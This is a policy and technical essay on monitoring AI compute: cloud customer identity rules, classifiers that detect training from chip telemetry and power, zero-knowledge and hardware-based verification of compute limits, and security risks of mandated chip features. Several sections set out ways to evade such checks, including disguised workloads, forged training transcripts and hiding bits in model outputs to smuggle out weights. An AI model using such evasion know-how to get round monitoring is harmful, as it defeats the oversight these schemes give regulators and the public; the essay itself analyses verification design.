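Cloud providers already hold much of the information that a monitoring rule would use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) surveys what large and small providers collect, based on interviews and published privacy policies. The table combines its findings with what an outsider could infer from each record.

| Record | What it contains | What a reader could infer | Who normally has it |
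|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity file | Names, identity documents, bank and tax details, internet addresses | Who is behind an account and where they work | Cloud provider |
| Billing record | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most compute the customer could have used | Cloud provider |
| Power and network traces | Electricity use, traffic between machines | Whether a cluster is training a model, and when training starts and stops | Data-centre operator |
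| Chip readings | Processor use, memory use, temperature | The same in more detail, and sometimes the kind of model | Some cloud providers |
| Location ping | Reply time of one identified chip | How far away the chip can be | Whoever runs the landmark server |
| Code and data | The model, its training data and its settings | Almost everything | The customer alone |

Someone who saw only the volume of a cluster's network traffic could often tell whether a developer was building a new model or running an existing one. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield explain that a cluster serving users needs a constant internet connection, whereas one training a model usually reads its data from local storage.

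A single location ping reveals very little. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the method gives no exact position and does not expose the data on the chip. But a complete set of pings reveals how many chips a company has. Suppose one company's 100,000 H100 chips all answer from the same area. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second and that training uses about 30% of that capacity. Together the chips would then perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in 39 days. A competitor with the full set of pings could estimate the company's largest possible training run and see when it expanded, without any information about its work. Analysts can already make rough estimates from public sources, so the added harm would come from replacing a rough figure with an exact one.

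### The proposed identity checks for cloud customers

The main US attempt to require identity files is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule proposed on 29 January 2024. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records on them and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Each report would have named the customer and disclosed that the training run existed.

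The rule's identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order about hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move on. The October 2023 order on AI added the training reports and the duties for resellers.

Providers could not have avoided the reporting duty by choosing not to monitor their customers. The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, explains that a provider would have "knowledge" of a transaction if it was aware that the transaction was highly probable, and that officials could infer this awareness from wilful blindness. A cautious provider would therefore have had reason to watch its customers' workloads, even though the rule was nominally about their identity.

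The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, objected that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them, so a rule about foreigners would also produce an identity file on every American customer. The coalition also argued that the definition of a cloud service was loose enough to include blogging platforms and online storage. If the definition included virtual private networks, people who used them to protect their privacy would first have to prove who they were.

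The coalition doubted that the rule would work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security had likewise concluded in September 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers and might increase friction with allies. Commerce had estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, whereas the coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The bank figures are a poor guide, since opening a cloud account would probably require much less investigation. The coalition also had a stake in the estimate because its members would have had to pay for the checks, but its point about Americans doesn't depend on the cost.

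These objections are strongest against the anti-hacking half of the rule, because a hacker may need only one cheap server, so a provider has to check everyone. But few customers rent enough chips to train a leading AI model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposes identity checks for compute above a threshold. Sastry and colleagues think a scheme limited to direct buyers of very large amounts would place almost no privacy burden on consumers.

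The checks on those few customers might have to go deeper, however, and so reveal more about each of them. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider facing a well-funded impostor may need the methods banks use for high-risk clients, such as commissioning intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners.

The rule has stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The revocation of the 2023 order in January 2025 had already removed the mandate for the training reports and reseller duties. But if the December 2026 defence bill requires Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, as McGuire says it would, providers will again have to find out who their remote users are.

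### The conflict with European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how organisations collect, use and export information about identifiable people. When Commerce first asked for views on identity checks in 2021, many commenters wanted rules that would help US law enforcement obtain domain-name data that the GDPR had made harder to get. Others wanted customers' data handled consistently with the GDPR or California's privacy law. In the 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in one sentence that it had sought consistency, either because European law did not protect the information or because an exemption applied. The Bureau did not specify which information or which exemption it meant.

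The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only if EU or member state law imposes it, so an American regulation does not qualify. Under the GDPR, a foreign authority's order to hand over personal data is also enforceable only under an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, unless the transfer has some other valid ground. A provider could argue that it had a legitimate interest in obeying American law, but it would have to show that this interest outweighed the customer's rights, and European regulators or courts might disagree.

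The conflict is limited, however, because the GDPR protects people and not companies. It covers the passport and internet address of a German engineer who opens a cloud account. It generally does not cover the employer's chip count or training schedule, which companies must protect through contracts and trade-secret law. A rule that tracked chips and named only corporate owners would mostly avoid the problem, while a register of each chip's current user might not. The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act allows flexibility for foreign privacy laws, which would help with personal data but do little to keep a company's information from its competitors.

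### How well monitors recognise AI training

A rule that covers only large training runs needs a way to recognise training. For years, the standard evidence that this was possible was a 95% accuracy figure for classifiers, programs that sort jobs into categories. Heim and colleagues cited the figure in 2024, and Ansari repeats it.

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released records of 3,430 labelled jobs from an MIT supercomputer, all of them AI training runs on ten types of neural network. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) then built classifiers that used the chips' power use, temperature, memory and activity to identify which type of network each job was training. The best were right more than 95% of the time, but they never had to distinguish training from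 other kinds of work.

The actual result is more worrying for privacy than the misdescribed one, because the readings contained no code or data yet were enough to identify a model's design. The classifiers chose from a short list of published designs, so they could not have reconstructed a secret one, but they might have shown that a company's new model resembled one known type more than another.

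Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, provide direct evidence that training can be recognised from a GPU's built-in readings. They recorded 1,404 runs of training and other work on nine Nvidia GPU models, taking nine readings once a second. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

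An observer can infer what kind of work a chip is doing from its power draw, without access to the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used an external probe to measure the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, a classifier separated training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) covers measurement at the power supply of a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the power draw rise and fall. In simulations, the paper's method caught at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

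The facility meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an electricity bill would not reveal a training run. But anyone allowed to install a fast enough meter could learn when a run began and ended without the developer's cooperation.

In April 2026 Ansari found that tests against disguised work were lacking, but some now exist. Detection still worked against most disguises, though Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43–87% of unfamiliar ones designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Nobody has yet published a test on a working frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at a time, Gargiulo used one, and Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data.

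### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the jobs it flags, because reportable training runs are rare. Suppose that customers run 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are reportable, and that the classifier catches 95% of reportable jobs (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the rest (its specificity). It would correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 4,995, which is 5% of the other 99,900. Fewer than one in fifty of its 5,090 flags would be right.

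Most follow-up inquiries would therefore involve innocent users. The easiest way for them to show they had done nothing wrong would be to explain what the job was, and perhaps to share the code or data. Thousands of customers could end up revealing their work even if the monitoring itself never inspected it. Heim and colleagues, who favour giving cloud providers a role in regulation, warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a mistake meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

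A modest gain in accuracy would still leave most flags wrong. With Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, the classifier would catch 99 of the 100 reportable jobs and wrongly flag about 3,060 others, so only about 3% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly the share of jobs that are reportable. Kimpson and colleagues reached that rate in simulation by monitoring for a whole day, and still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise they found.

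Ignoring small jobs would help more. Heim and colleagues propose that providers first use billing records to identify customers with enough chips for a large training run. If that left 1,000 of the 100,000 jobs, including all 100 reportable ones, the original 95% classifier would flag 140 jobs, 95 of them correctly. Before contacting a regulator, providers could then compare each remaining job with what the customer had declared. Scanning only the largest jobs therefore greatly weakens the base-rate objection, which is strong when providers scan every job.

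However, the mistakes would affect some customers more than others. Kimpson and colleagues found that other work with a similar rhythm also sets off their detector. A customer who did such work every day could face the same inquiry repeatedly unless the provider recorded that it had cleared the work.

### Data that companies already collect

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that companies already collect more revealing information than a location check would. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that operators track the power use and temperature of each GPU, that Nvidia promotes such monitoring to its customers, and that power patterns could reveal training schedules. It argues that confirming a chip is within about 50 miles of a given place is a small intrusion by comparison.

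This comparison of the data is convincing. But the campaigners also say that companies would keep the location data and contact the authorities only about evidence of diversion or tampering. That was a fair description of how a mandate could work, but the June 2026 amendment would let Commerce keep its own record of where every covered chip abroad was and who was using it. The campaigners' assurance would therefore depend on how the department used that power.

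The comparison also leaves out consent, purpose and recipient. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence began as an opt-in maintenance service that operators agreed to by contract, benefited from and could stop using. Under a mandate, the operator could not refuse, the purpose would be to find lawbreakers, and the information could reach a government able to prosecute the operator or cut off its supply of chips. Governments can already demand a provider's records in particular cases, as Heim and colleagues note, but a mandate could require disclosure from everyone, without prior suspicion.

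Nvidia weakened the claim that private collection is voluntary when it required newer overseas cloud firms to use Fleet Intelligence. These firms can refuse only by giving up their supply of Nvidia chips, which for many would mean leaving the business. The maintenance tool had become an enforcement tool about six months after its general release, and no new law limited how Nvidia could use the data. This supports the critics' fear that data gathered for one purpose will later be used for another.

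Even the original consent was incomplete, because only the operator gave it, not its tenants. An AI developer that rents a cluster may not know what the chip maker can see. The developer can insist on a contract that forbids the cloud provider from sharing such readings with Nvidia, but a contract cannot override a law that requires the provider to disclose them.

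## Checking compliance while learning less

Mandated monitoring would do less damage if it didn't require access to revealing data. A verifier usually needs to answer only one question, such as whether a chip is outside China or whether a training run stayed under a limit. Chip readings, code and training data matter only as evidence for the answer. Designers of privacy-preserving verification look for ways to let a developer prove the answer without disclosing that evidence.

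Many of their designs use hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from files. Changing one character of a file changes its hash, and nobody can in practice work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer that hands over the hash of a model can therefore reveal the file later to prove which model it was using, but it can't substitute another.

### Location checks that return only a distance

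A landmark's operator learns little more from a ping than how far away one chip can be, but each additional landmark reveals more about the chip's location. In the earlier example, the 8-millisecond reply to Singapore could also have come from Kuala Lumpur. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur received a reply from the same chip after 1 millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 kilometres of that city. The verifier would then know roughly which data centre the chip was in, when it needed to know only that the chip was not in China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide. A system built only to catch smuggling needs far fewer, and privacy is a reason not to add more.

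A mandate could also require the operator to keep the timings, delete them after a set period and tell the government only which chips had failed. The operator could still count each company's chips, so owners would have to trust it. They would also depend on the chip maker, which installs the keys that identify the chips.

Pings have the best practical record of any design here because Nvidia's location software uses them. The Chip Security Act is mainly about where chips are, so checking compliance with it doesn't require anything more revealing than pings. Rules about what developers do with their chips are harder to check.

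### Tests inside a protected chip

To run a safety test in a trusted execution environment, the developer and the verifier would agree on a test program and record its hash. The developer would then load the encrypted model into the protected area. The hardware would decrypt the model, run the test and sign a statement containing the score and the hashes of the program and the model. The verifier would check the signature with the chip maker's public key.

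The developer has to read the test program before agreeing to it, because the program determines what information leaves the protected area. A program that returned the model's answers to a million chosen questions would reveal far more than one that returned only a score. Information can also escape through side channels, which are measurable signals, such as timing and power draw, that vary with the secret data.

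Attestation is fast and already in commercial use, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that it works only on chips with the right features and moves trust to the chip vendor's root keys, firmware and resistance to side channels. An American regulator checking an American company might be content to rely on Nvidia, but the Chinese government would have little reason to do so if it were checking the same company under a treaty.

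Inspecting the chips would not fully reassure it either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of ways to verify how a chip was designed and made. The survey concluded that no single technique gave enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could tamper with a circuit design bought from another firm, alter individual transistors or swap a piece of silicon inside the package, and no software update could repair the damage.

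### Re-running a sample of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check how a developer trained a model without watching the training. The system would work as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip copies the part of the model in the chip's memory to the developer's own storage, and saves a hash of it for the verifier.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run. It contains the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model saved at intervals. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
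3. Inspectors pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and collect the saved hashes.
4. The developer loads the transcript into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
5. The cluster picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and tests whether it arrives close to the later one. It can then check the transcript against the rules and report whether the developer complied.

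Inspectors would need to check only a small share of a company's chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a 30-day run of about 10²⁵ operations. Shavit assumes 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, so the run would occupy about 3,800 chips. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold evidence by the end of the run. A chip picked at random from the company's stock then has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and inspecting 63 chips gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does. Repeating this every 30 days would take about 770 inspections a year, covering less than 1% of the company's chips.

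Shavit calculated that a worldwide stock of 10 million faster chips would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because snapshots from the first half of such a run look the same as those from a legal one.

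Forged transcripts are a harder problem. Two runs of the same training slowly diverge because of small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers, so the cluster has to accept an approximate match, which a forger can exploit. Researchers have already fooled early versions of the checkpoint test. A government hiding an illegal run might also spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they can't yet know which snapshots the chips will save. It isn't clear that this works for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data during training.

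Nobody has built the whole system. If it worked, the verifier would receive only a list of hashes and a verdict. But the developer would have to keep complete transcripts, including checkpoints that may take up terabytes each, until the inspectors had finished with them. Anyone who stole that archive would get the model, the data and the training method together.

Hashes and spot checks can also verify a model's individual answers with very little computation, but with some loss of privacy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveals the values along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full cryptographic proof. But the provider's 3.4-megabyte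 response contains some of the model's real weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so each check gives the verifier a little of what the provider wants to hide.

### Proofs that reveal only the result

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer writes the calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The proof compresses the equations because checking them all directly would be slow. Many current systems do this with a method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of, say, a million terms to one small claim by halving the problem in each of 20 rounds. The developer must answer a random challenge in every round, and a false claim is overwhelmingly likely to fail at least one. Additional masking keeps the committed values hidden.

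The verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker, because the guarantee depends on mathematics and standard cryptographic assumptions. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. AI chips are built for approximate arithmetic on short numbers, whereas these proofs need exact arithmetic and must account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software processes the model one layer at a time.

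Proofs about running a finished model have improved quickly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that is 40 to 64 times faster than the 2024 system zkLLM, measured per parameter and token (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). Anthropic's FlashProve has handled a model with about 400 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) instead certifies how well a finished model performs. The table gives costs reported by Xia and colleagues, Solberg, and Song. The tests used different hardware and security settings, so the figures are not a ranking.

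| System | What it proves | Cost of the proof | Hides the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | About 13 minutes on one GPU | Yes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step of a model with 3–13 billion parameters | 2–4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | The performance of a finished 13-billion-parameter model on text chosen by an auditor | 131 seconds for a 512-token test | Yes |
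| Sable | A whole reply from a 32-billion-parameter model | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41–50 times as long as computing them | No |
| FlashProve | By default, the next token from a 400-billion-parameter model | 71–93 times as long as processing the prompt | Yes |
| Attestable | Output from a 31-billion-parameter model | One second for 53 tokens on one GPU | Yes |

Attestable's figure is the least certain. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up itself calls its benchmarks alpha results.

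Sable is fast partly because it is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that a company using Sable with a secret model would leak the weights after about 20,000 proofs, and therefore recommends the current version for auditing models whose weights are already public. Sable also proves the output of a whole-number version of the model, which picks the same most likely token as the original only 86.3% of the time. Song objects to this kind of substitution in general because the proof then concerns a model the company does not normally serve.

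Song's own design leaves the normal service unchanged and proves random samples of its work. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

Training is much further from being provable. At VeriLoRA's ratio of 1,000 to one, proving every step of a 90-day training run would take about 250 years on the same hardware. zkLLMPoT avoids this delay because it does not examine the training. Its certificate would be enough to enforce a rule requiring a certain safety score, but not a compute limit, since a developer that had used ten times the permitted compute could obtain an equally valid certificate.

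### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

In the version of FlexHEG that Ansari describes, a "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. It could count the chip's operations, compare the total with an agreed rule and sign a short report that the chip had complied.

The guarantee processor could see the model and the data in full, so it would have access to far more than most other monitors. A landmark server, for example, never handles a customer's model. The processor's owner has to be sure that it sends out only the signed report, and the verifier has to be sure that it really does the counting.

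This is why its designers recommend open designs. If the processor uses a published root of trust, such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, engineers on both sides can look for hidden channels and for ways to switch off the counter. Shavit notes that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft had agreed by 2023 to adopt Caliptra, so part of the underlying technology has industry support.

A published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Someone would have to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matched the published files, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list among the open research problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The rules that the processor enforces are also meant to be changeable, hence "flexible" in its name. An owner who approved the current reports would need some assurance about who could authorise future ones.

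Ansari warns that one processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published figures on how much it would slow the AI chip. No working prototype exists. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years to design, certify and install. They think open designs like FlexHEG would take longer because several countries would have to agree on the hardware.

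### Network taps and shared secure facilities

Monitoring equipment outside the chips could be ready sooner than security features inside them, and could work with chips already in use. Baker and colleagues divide international verification into six layers, each of which could work largely on its own. The layers are security features inside the chips, taps in the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and Baker and colleagues would keep it confidential and narrow in scope to protect unrelated secrets.

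Cankaya and colleagues have designed a network tap for the edge of a data centre. All traffic in and out passes through it. The tap overwrites spare fields in each packet of data, where a developer might hide a message, and sends the packets on according to a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no signal. It also hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes, while the developer stores the original traffic.

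Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes, and an optical splitter on the processor's outgoing cable gives the developer a copy of everything it sends. If the processor sent the verifier a customer's prompt, the developer would see it. When the tap needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the tap combines the two numbers so that neither side can control the result.

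The verifier later picks some hashes and asks the developer to take the matching traffic to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same output. Checking 3,200 random records would give a 96% chance of catching a developer that had misreported one record in a thousand.

The weak point is the ordinary output of AI models. Because of rounding differences, a repeated calculation does not always pick exactly the same token, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies. A cheat could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 busy GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The developer could prevent this by making its software give exactly the same output every time. DeepSeek released software in 2026 that reportedly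 does this with little loss of speed.

The tap exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Existing commercial equipment runs much closer to that speed. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

The secure facility may be harder to set up than the tap. The developer has to bring in real prompts, code and weights and be certain that none of them leave, while the verifier has to be certain that the developer hasn't rigged the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order". But each side can at least take its own physical precautions, such as posting guards, supplying some of the computers and inspecting the cables.

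### Proving that a run stayed under a compute limit

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations. A developer plans a run of 950,000 steps, each taking 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, for a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵, about as much as Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters. The developer wants to prove that it complied without revealing the model or its data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a protocol for this case that combines hashes, a network tap and zero-knowledge proofs:

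1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the model's design, its starting weights, the training data and the developer's promises, including the limit of 10²⁶.
2. The verifier picks random examples from the committed data. The developer trains the model on them for one step and proves that it followed the committed design.
3. During the real run, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. The tap separately hashes the traffic between machines, so the developer can't simply invent a run that never took place.
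4. The verifier picks a step and 4,605 random entries from its results. The developer repeats the step and proves that those entries are correct. If at least 1% of the entries in the full set were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10²⁰.
5. Each proof adds the operations in a step to a running total and confirms that the total is still below 10²⁶.

The verifier receives hashes and a proof of about 200 kilobytes. The developer keeps the weights, the data and the detailed design private, although the verifier can infer the number of layers and the model's approximate scale.

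The protocol also makes the running total public, so the verifier would learn that the run had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and could work out from the number of steps that each step had used 4 × 10¹⁹. This would leak information about compute use, which developers often treat as a trade secret. A stricter version could also hide the total and prove only that it was below the limit.

In theory, the method is affordable because it proves only samples of the work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that full zero-knowledge verification would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. They estimate that their method would add 2–10% to the developer's costs, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips repeat calculations exactly, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2% in tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight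 GPUs. They think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months.

That schedule depends on solving open problems. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation that adjusts a model's weights during training) for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. If such a proof is impossible in practice, the protocol would need a redesign. The protocol also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), though many leading models depend on both.

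Even with a perfect proof of the declared run, a developer could cheat by secretly training a model first and then declaring its weights as the starting weights of a new run. Shavit would prevent this by requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a short random seed, which the verifier could check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this check for a later version.

The other way is to do a second run on chips that the developer says were idle or doing something else. To rule this out, the verifier has to account for the chips' time. At the rate used earlier, 100,000 H100s can perform about 9.5 × 10²⁶ useful operations in a year. A hidden run at the treaty limit would need little more than a tenth of that, so the verifier would have to account for almost 90% of the year's capacity. This assumes that training uses 30% of a chip's full speed. To allow for a developer that used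 the full speed, the verifier would have to account for about 97%.

### How far privacy and verification conflict

Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict. For a calculation that the developer has declared, the conflict is mostly about how much computation a proof requires. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier could in principle confirm that a run was under the limit and learn nothing else, with a negligible chance of error. Proofs about running models need much less computation than they did two years ago, and the same may happen for proofs about training.

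The conflict is much harder to resolve when the verifier needs to know that nothing else happened. A proof about one training run cannot rule out another, so the verifier has to know how many chips the developer has and what almost all of them were doing. The developer can still hide what each job was for, but it has to reveal roughly how much computing it can do. That may be the information that a company with secret expansion plans, or a defence ministry with a hidden data centre, most wants to protect.

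Some rules also depend on facts outside the computer. Suppose a developer must prove that human experts judged its model safe, but wants to keep the model outputs they read confidential. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, study calculations that rely on an outside source such as human judgement, a physical experiment or the web. They prove, in a standard idealised model of cryptography, that no zero-knowledge method can cover all such calculations, even if both sides have far more computing time than the original task took. The problem disappears if the source signs each answer. In this example, the experts would have to sign their judgements, and everyone would have to trust that the signatures were theirs.

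Failed proofs can reveal information too. Song shows that if rounding errors sometimes prevent an honest provider from producing a proof, the pattern of failures depends on the hidden calculation, so an observer who sees enough failures can learn something about it. A verifier could excuse such failures to protect honest providers, but dishonest providers could then blame rounding errors for their own missing proofs.

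Zero-knowledge proofs narrow the gap most, because the verifier can check them without relying on a supplier or seeing the data. Taps with optical splitters also narrow it, since each side can watch the other's equipment. Attestation mostly moves the trust to the hardware maker, as does the weaker version of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' protocol, which replaces the verifier's own tap with a network card that signs its reports. FlexHEG would do the same unless outsiders could inspect the finished processors as well as the published design. Re-running training moves the trust to a facility, which rivals can at least guard together.

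Relying on the hardware maker can still be reasonable within one country. A developer may prefer a signed report from an Nvidia chip to a government inspector who reads its code, and the government can punish Nvidia if the reports are false. Rival states can't punish each other's suppliers this way. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around both the on-chip and off-chip technical layers until research advances substantially. A treaty signed before then would have to rely more on inspectors and informants, who are available now but see things that a well-designed proof would hide.

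## Whether a required mechanism weakens chip security

A check that reveals almost nothing about a company's work could still make its chips easier to attack. Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that a feature the government requires on every exported chip is a single point of failure, because one flaw in it would expose all the chips at once. Many also argue that smugglers could fool the feature, which is a separate objection, because a location check that fails to stop smugglers does not necessarily harm honest users of the same chip.

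### One flaw in every chip

Nvidia set out its objection in August 2025, soon after Chinese officials questioned it about possible backdoors, which are ways into a system that bypass its normal protections. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building kill switches and backdoors into chips "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

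Reber argues that engineers keep systems safe by layering protections, so that no single fault can bring them down. A kill switch defeats this approach because whoever controls it can stop the chip regardless of the other protections. Reber compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. Nvidia's GPUs also run in CT scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, so an attack could hurt people with no connection to AI companies.

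Reber objected to remote disablement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy extended the objection to location checks in its response to the original May 2025 bill. It argued that manufacturers would sell the same chips at home and to allies, so a hacker who found a flaw in the location feature might learn where governments and armed forces kept theirs. The Center also feared that the feature could let attackers shut chips down, which could cost lives if medical or safety systems had no backup. Old chips might keep such a flaw for years, and security teams already struggle with products near the end of their lives.

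In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that nobody had tested the technology at global scale, against determined adversaries, or for reliability and security. They argued that demonstrations in controlled settings were a poor guide to how it would perform across tens of millions of chips and servers. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to lead a technical review before Congress required anything.

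That request was reasonable, but it has been only partly met. Nvidia's location software now runs at scale, though mostly for cooperative customers. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary could give it the job, but the June 2026 amendment doesn't mention NIST or require a security trial before the first rule takes effect.

The same amendment covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, so it would exempt most of the equipment on Reber's list. But a hospital might send its scans to a data-centre GPU for analysis, and the amendment would cover an allied government's imported chips. Although it exempts chips in the United States, a manufacturer might find it cheaper to put the same firmware on every chip than to maintain a separate export version, and American agencies could then end up with a feature the law did not require.

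### The Clipper chip

Reber and the Center both cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency designed to encrypt phone calls and other communications. The Clinton administration proposed it in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy, an arrangement called key escrow. During a call, the phone sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained an encrypted copy of the temporary key for that call. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use it to recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

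In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a serious flaw in the Clipper chip's design. A user could forge an access field that other Clipper devices would accept but that was useless to investigators, keeping the strong encryption while denying the government access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor, but it did not let strangers listen to calls.

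According to the Center, only one commercial phone included the Clipper chip, and support in the administration and Congress disappeared because of the dangers of deliberately weakening security. The episode shows that official assurances about a required mechanism can be wrong, and that unwilling users may find a way round it. It is weaker evidence that criminals will exploit such a mechanism, since Clipper was never used widely enough to be a valuable target.

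The analogy also depends on what an outside party must hold for each mechanism to work.

| Mechanism | What the outside party holds | What an intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | A copy of every chip's secret key | Decrypt private calls |
| Location ping | Public keys and reply times | Learn roughly where chips are, or falsify results |
| Offline licensing | The secret key that signs licences | Issue licences to smugglers, or block renewals until chips stop |
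| Remote disablement | The secret key that signs stop commands | Shut chips down |

A location ping is very different from Clipper because the verifier never holds the chip's secret key. Someone who broke into the landmark servers could steal location records, or report false delays that make honest owners look like smugglers, but couldn't read a model or stop a chip. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that tracking could do more to broadcast sensitive sites than to protect them. That is a good reason to store few records and guard them well.

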